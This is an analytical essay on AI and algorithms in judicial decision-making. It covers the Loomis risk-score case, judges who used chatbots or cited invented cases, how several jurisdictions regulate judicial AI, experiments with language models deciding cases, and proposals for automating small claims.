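Eric Loomis was charged in Wisconsin over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, officials gave the judge a report with scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. It rates three kinds of risk from one to ten, and Loomis scored high on all three.

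The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison, but the prosecutor relied on them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the score violated due process for three reasons, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected:

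- He could not check its accuracy, because the developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret. The court replied that he could check his criminal record and his own answers.
- It described a group of similar offenders, so it denied him an individual sentence. The court thought this would be a problem if the score had determined the sentence, but it was only one factor.
- It took account of gender. The court accepted that this made predictions more accurate, and Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his gender.

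The reply about accuracy is the weakest. Loomis could correct a wrong date of birth, but he could not find out whether the program gave his age too much weight. His expert testified that the judge did not even know whether the program compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin.

The court allowed judges to consider the score, with limits. A report that includes the score must warn judges that the method is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may overstate the risk from minority offenders, and that its designers did not develop it for sentencing. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that judges may not use the score to lengthen or shorten a sentence, but may use it when considering alternatives to prison or setting the terms of probation. This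 distinction is thin, because a judge who decides that a defendant is too risky for probation has usually decided to imprison him.

Critics object that warnings do not make a judge independent of the score. If she sees an eight out of ten and reads that the tool may overstate the risk from minority offenders, she cannot tell whether the right figure is seven or four. She may also be unable to ignore a number once she has seen it. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine gave sentences of about eight months on average, while those who rolled three gave about five.

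The judge in *Loomis* later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, since the trials of pretrial scores found only a modest effect on judges. But neither he nor an appeal court could verify this, and the ruling depends on the score not having been decisive. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, would have required judges to record meaningful reasoning about the tool. This would help an appeal court find obvious misuse, but a judge can write good reasons for a sentence that the score has already influenced. A provisional sentence recorded before the judge opens the report would be better evidence of whether the score changed the outcome.

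### ChatGPT in a Cartagena court

In January 2023, Colombian judge Juan Manuel Padilla quoted ChatGPT in his ruling on an appeal about an autistic boy whose mother could not afford his treatment. A lower court had already ordered the insurer to waive its fees and pay for transport to therapy. According to Vice's *A Judge Just Used ChatGPT to Make a Court Decision*, Padilla asked the chatbot, among other things, whether an autistic minor was exempt from fees for therapy. He upheld the order and included the chatbot's answers in full. He wrote that they did not replace his decision and that he wanted to save drafting time.

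The Constitutional Court of Colombia reviewed the case because it was unclear whether a judge or a chatbot had decided it. Colombians have a right to their "natural judge", the one the law designates in advance. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the court found no violation of due process, because Judge Padilla had reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. His ruling set out his conclusion, the constitutional provisions and a precedent with similar facts before it turned to the chatbot. The court also found that he had protected the boy's privacy by entering no personal data, but that he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility.

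The court told judges to follow 12 principles, including verification, human control and the "non-substitution of human rationality". It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance within four months, which the council did that December.

The order of paragraphs in a ruling is weak evidence of the order of the judge's reasoning. Padilla could have consulted ChatGPT first and described the exchange last. In this case the court's account is plausible, because the lower court had reached the same result and a precedent supported it. In a closer case, a judge could easily appear to meet the test by describing the exchange last.

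The Quebec court's reasoning also shows a drawback of consulting a chatbot after deciding. A judge who asks it for arguments supporting her answer is less likely to discover that she was wrong. She would do better to ask for the best arguments against her draft and check whether she can answer them.

### Invented cases and leftover text

A Quebec court annulled an arbitral award over AI-generated reasoning, which Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. A care home had claimed about C$1.2 million from a health authority for places it had kept available. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the home's association had given notice about two and a half years late. Every authority he relied on for his own reasoning either did not exist or did not support his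 point.

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on invented citations and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. The court inferred that he had delegated his authority to AI and failed to review the result. The invented citations prove that he did not check his sources, though not quite that software chose the outcome. The court thought this distinction mattered little here, because the citations were central to his reasoning and checking them might have changed his mind. It added that minor use of AI, or a few wrong references, would not necessarily invalidate an award.

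The arbitrator may have been right about the law, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in another contract. But that could not prevent annulment, because a court in annulment proceedings examines whether the arbitrator followed the agreed procedure and cannot reconsider the merits.

A South African appeal ended differently because the judges could consider the merits. An acting judge in Johannesburg had decided where two separated parents should send their children to school, in a judgment with at least 11 false or inaccurate citations. According to allAfrica's *Acting Judge Told to Explain Possible Ai 'Hallucinations' in Judgment*, three judges dismissed the father's appeal because the result was correct. One of them, Ingrid Opperman, made no finding on whether the acting judge had used AI but referred him to the lawyers' regulator. The dismissal spares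 the family a second trial, although the original ruling against the father cited law that did not exist.

Chatbot text left in a ruling is weaker evidence than invented cases, because it shows only that the judge used a chatbot. In Esquel, Argentina, Judge Carlos Richeri sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison for robbery. La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) reported that the ruling still contained a line in which the chatbot presented its revised version of a section. The appeal court annulled the conviction on its own initiative because it could not verify how the judge arrived at his reasons.

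On 13 March 2026, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that courts review the reasons a judge states, and that a judge's deliberations, including the tools used, are secret. The province has binding rules on judges' use of AI, but a breach invalidates a ruling only if it substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or harms a party. A new panel must now hear Payalef's original appeal, in which he can challenge the judge's stated reasons.

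An appeal court in Cagliari, Italy, reached a similar conclusion about a ruling that contained part of the judge's chat with AI. According to UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge's dialogue with AI*, the court held that the text did not prove that the judge had let AI interpret the law, assess the evidence or decide the case. The losing company has appealed to Italy's highest court.

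A junior judge in Andhra Pradesh, India, cited four fake, AI-generated cases in a property dispute. The state's high court let his decision stand because he had acted in good faith. Origo's *Mesterséges intelligencia által generált, hamis ítéletekre hivatkozott egy bíró* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that India's Supreme Court suspended the decision and said that citing invented cases could be misconduct and not merely an error.

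In the United States, a federal appeals court took a Mississippi case away from Judge Henry Wingate in October 2026. His order blocking a state law against diversity programmes had named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. He said a clerk had drafted the order with AI and that it was filed by mistake, but his corrected version still cited a non-existent case. The appeal judges also objected to his legal analysis, according to passages quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a conservative commentary, so the ruling is not a clear example of a court setting an order aside because of AI.

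In Colombia, a defence lawyer found a draft conviction with an 18-year sentence in the court file before the trial had ended. The draft showed signs of AI use, and the country's Supreme Court ruled that the defendant's right to an impartial trial needed protection, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. A judge who wrote the same draft without AI would have prejudged the case just as much.

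These cases came to light because someone was careless. A judge who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks its citations could leave everything else to the chatbot without anyone noticing. The Argentine court has good reason to protect deliberations, since a judge who must disclose every note may become afraid to change her mind. But that protection also hides a judge who delegates the whole decision to AI. A duty to disclose substantial use of AI would help, although it would depend on judges' honesty.

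### Where the rules draw the line

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts, along with systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61 excludes purely administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments, and states that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Because the recital is part of the preamble, it does not itself prohibit an AI judge. The Act's binding articles require human oversight of these systems and leave the organisation of courts largely to national law.

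Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and adopting rulings. An Italian judge who let software determine which witness to believe would therefore break the law, even if she chose the sentence herself.

Non-binding guidance for judges in England and Wales, last revised in October 2025, treats AI as potentially useful for summarising text and administrative work. It advises judges against using AI for legal analysis or for researching law they cannot verify, and it makes them personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. Judges generally don't have to disclose how they prepared a judgment.

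New South Wales has been more cautious than most jurisdictions, as its chief justice acknowledged in a speech (Bell, 2025). Its judges may not use generative AI to formulate reasons, analyse evidence for a judgment or even proofread a draft.

China's Supreme People's Court was more enthusiastic about AI in an opinion of December 2022. The opinion encourages courts to use AI to find similar cases, check evidence and draft documents, but forbids AI from deciding in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. It also supports warnings when a ruling deviates from similar cases. These warnings can reveal judges who rule arbitrarily, but they also give judges a reason to follow the software when their superiors see the warnings.

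Brazil's National Council of Justice classifies courts' AI tools by risk in Resolution 615/2025. The resolution rates software that drafts text for a judge to revise as low-risk and software that evaluates evidence or interprets facts as high-risk. Judges may use language models as aids but not as autonomous decision-makers, and they can choose whether to mention this use in a ruling.

| Rules | Legal research | Drafting | Assessing evidence | Deciding |
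|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Allowed, high-risk | Allowed, often high-risk | Allowed as an aid, high-risk | Human, under recital 61 |
| Italy | Allowed as support | Allowed as support | Judge only | Judge only |
| England and Wales | Discouraged if the judge cannot verify it | Not banned, judge responsible | Summaries allowed, analysis discouraged | Judge |
| New South Wales | Allowed with care | Banned for reasons | Banned | Judge |
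| China | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged as an aid | Judge only |
| Brazil | Allowed | Allowed, judge revises | Allowed as an aid, high-risk | Judge |

UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, also treat AI as an aid that should not replace a judge's decision. They are not binding, but they may influence countries that have no rules of their own.

The last column shows near agreement, so the rules differ mainly in how they treat evidence. Summaries are hard to classify because they fall between research and fact-finding. If software reduces 3,000 pages of evidence to 30, it determines which 2,970 pages the judge is unlikely to read. England allows summaries and expects the judge to check them, but a full check would take almost as long as reading the file. A sensible compromise would let the judge use a summary to find her way around the evidence but require her to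 read every document on which a disputed fact depends.

### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used a language model to repeat an earlier experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal by a convicted war criminal. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether precedent supported his conviction. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had no clear effect.

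Unlike the judges, GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy, which made it resemble the law students in the earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like the judges by changing its instructions, but failed. They call it a formalist, meaning that it applies legal rules without much regard for their results.

Their follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave GPT-5 and 61 federal judges a dispute about which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so about half the time.

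These results will encourage anyone who wants judges to apply the law consistently, but they do not show that the model is the better judge. An experienced judge may depart from a rule because it would cause an injustice the legislature did not intend, or because she likes one party more. In the second case the losing litigant has a fair complaint, but the experiments cannot show which reason applied.

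The experiments also gave participants the facts, whereas in many trials the main question is what happened, and the judge has to decide which witness to believe. No one went to prison or lost money as a result of the participants' answers.

Other studies found models less reliable. Jonathan Choi (2025) showed that models' answers about the meaning of legal texts could change when a question was worded slightly differently. In court, this would give an advantage to whichever party worked out what wording produced the answer it wanted. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for Poland's appeal chamber for public procurement. GPT-4.1 extracted formal details such as dates with more than 97% accuracy, but the examiners would have disqualified its written ruling. One said it "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". GPT-4.1 is now old, and newer models would probably do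 better, but good style will still make errors harder to notice for a judge who has little time to check a draft.

Automated decisions should also be compared with the decisions human judges actually make. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which Israeli parole boards granted fewer requests as a session went on and more after a meal break. Critics have suggested that the order of the cases explains much of this pattern. Even so, courts seldom measure how often their judges would decide the same case differently, so it is usually unclear how consistent software would have to be to improve on them.

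### Small claims with a right to a judge

The case for automation is strongest in small disputes. If a landlord keeps a tenant's €300 deposit, and she would have to wait a year for a hearing and lose a day's pay to attend it, she may give up. Her right to a human judge then does nothing for her. Article 6 also guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. A program could read the lease and photographs and issue a reasoned ruling the same week, and either side could reject that ruling and have a judge decide instead.

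European law already allows courts to automate part of the process for recovering unpaid debts. Under the European order for payment procedure, created in 2006 for cross-border cases, a creditor submits a form, and the court's examination "may take the form of an automated procedure". The debtor then has 30 days to object, without giving reasons, and an objection moves the case to ordinary court proceedings. Because the procedure is for uncontested claims, software does not have to choose between two accounts of what happened.

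Extending automated rulings to contested claims raises a difficulty under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Strasbourg court allows an administrative or professional body to decide first without meeting all the article's requirements, as long as a court with full power over the facts and the law can decide the case again. In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), it refused to extend this exception to ordinary courts, which must provide a fair trial from the start. A legislature would therefore be safer presenting the automated ruling as a proposed settlement that becomes binding unless someone objects.

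If software decides a tenant's case, the tenant should get a new hearing before a human judge, at little or no cost and without having to show any mistake. An ordinary appeal would not be enough, because the tenant would have to prove that the software made a legal error, and the judge would start from the software's findings of fact.

Suppose a court hears 10,000 small claims a year and each hearing takes two hours, for a total of 20,000 hours. If software ruled first and 15% of the cases went to a judge, the hearings would take 3,000 hours. Judges could hear those cases sooner and spend longer on them. But if the software were wrong in 8% of cases, it would make 800 mistakes. If half the people affected objected and judges corrected all those mistakes, 400 would remain. Automation would then reduce errors only if judges would get more than 4% of cases wrong when deciding all of them themselves.

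Most of the remaining 400 mistakes would probably hurt individual consumers, because a company that files thousands of claims knows when to object. European consumer law addresses part of this problem. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the Court of Justice held that courts in payment order cases must be able to examine, on their own initiative, whether contract terms are unfair. An automated system should do the same, and send a case to a judge if it finds a suspicious term or the consumer has not responded.

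Parties can also choose automation in advance, though some laws limit this. French law, for example, allows only a natural person to arbitrate domestic cases. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes that the parties submit on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing each award. Two building firms with lawyers can judge whether the savings are worth the risk. But a customer who accepts the same procedure in the small print of a phone contract has hardly chosen it, so she should still be able to go to a judge once a dispute arises.
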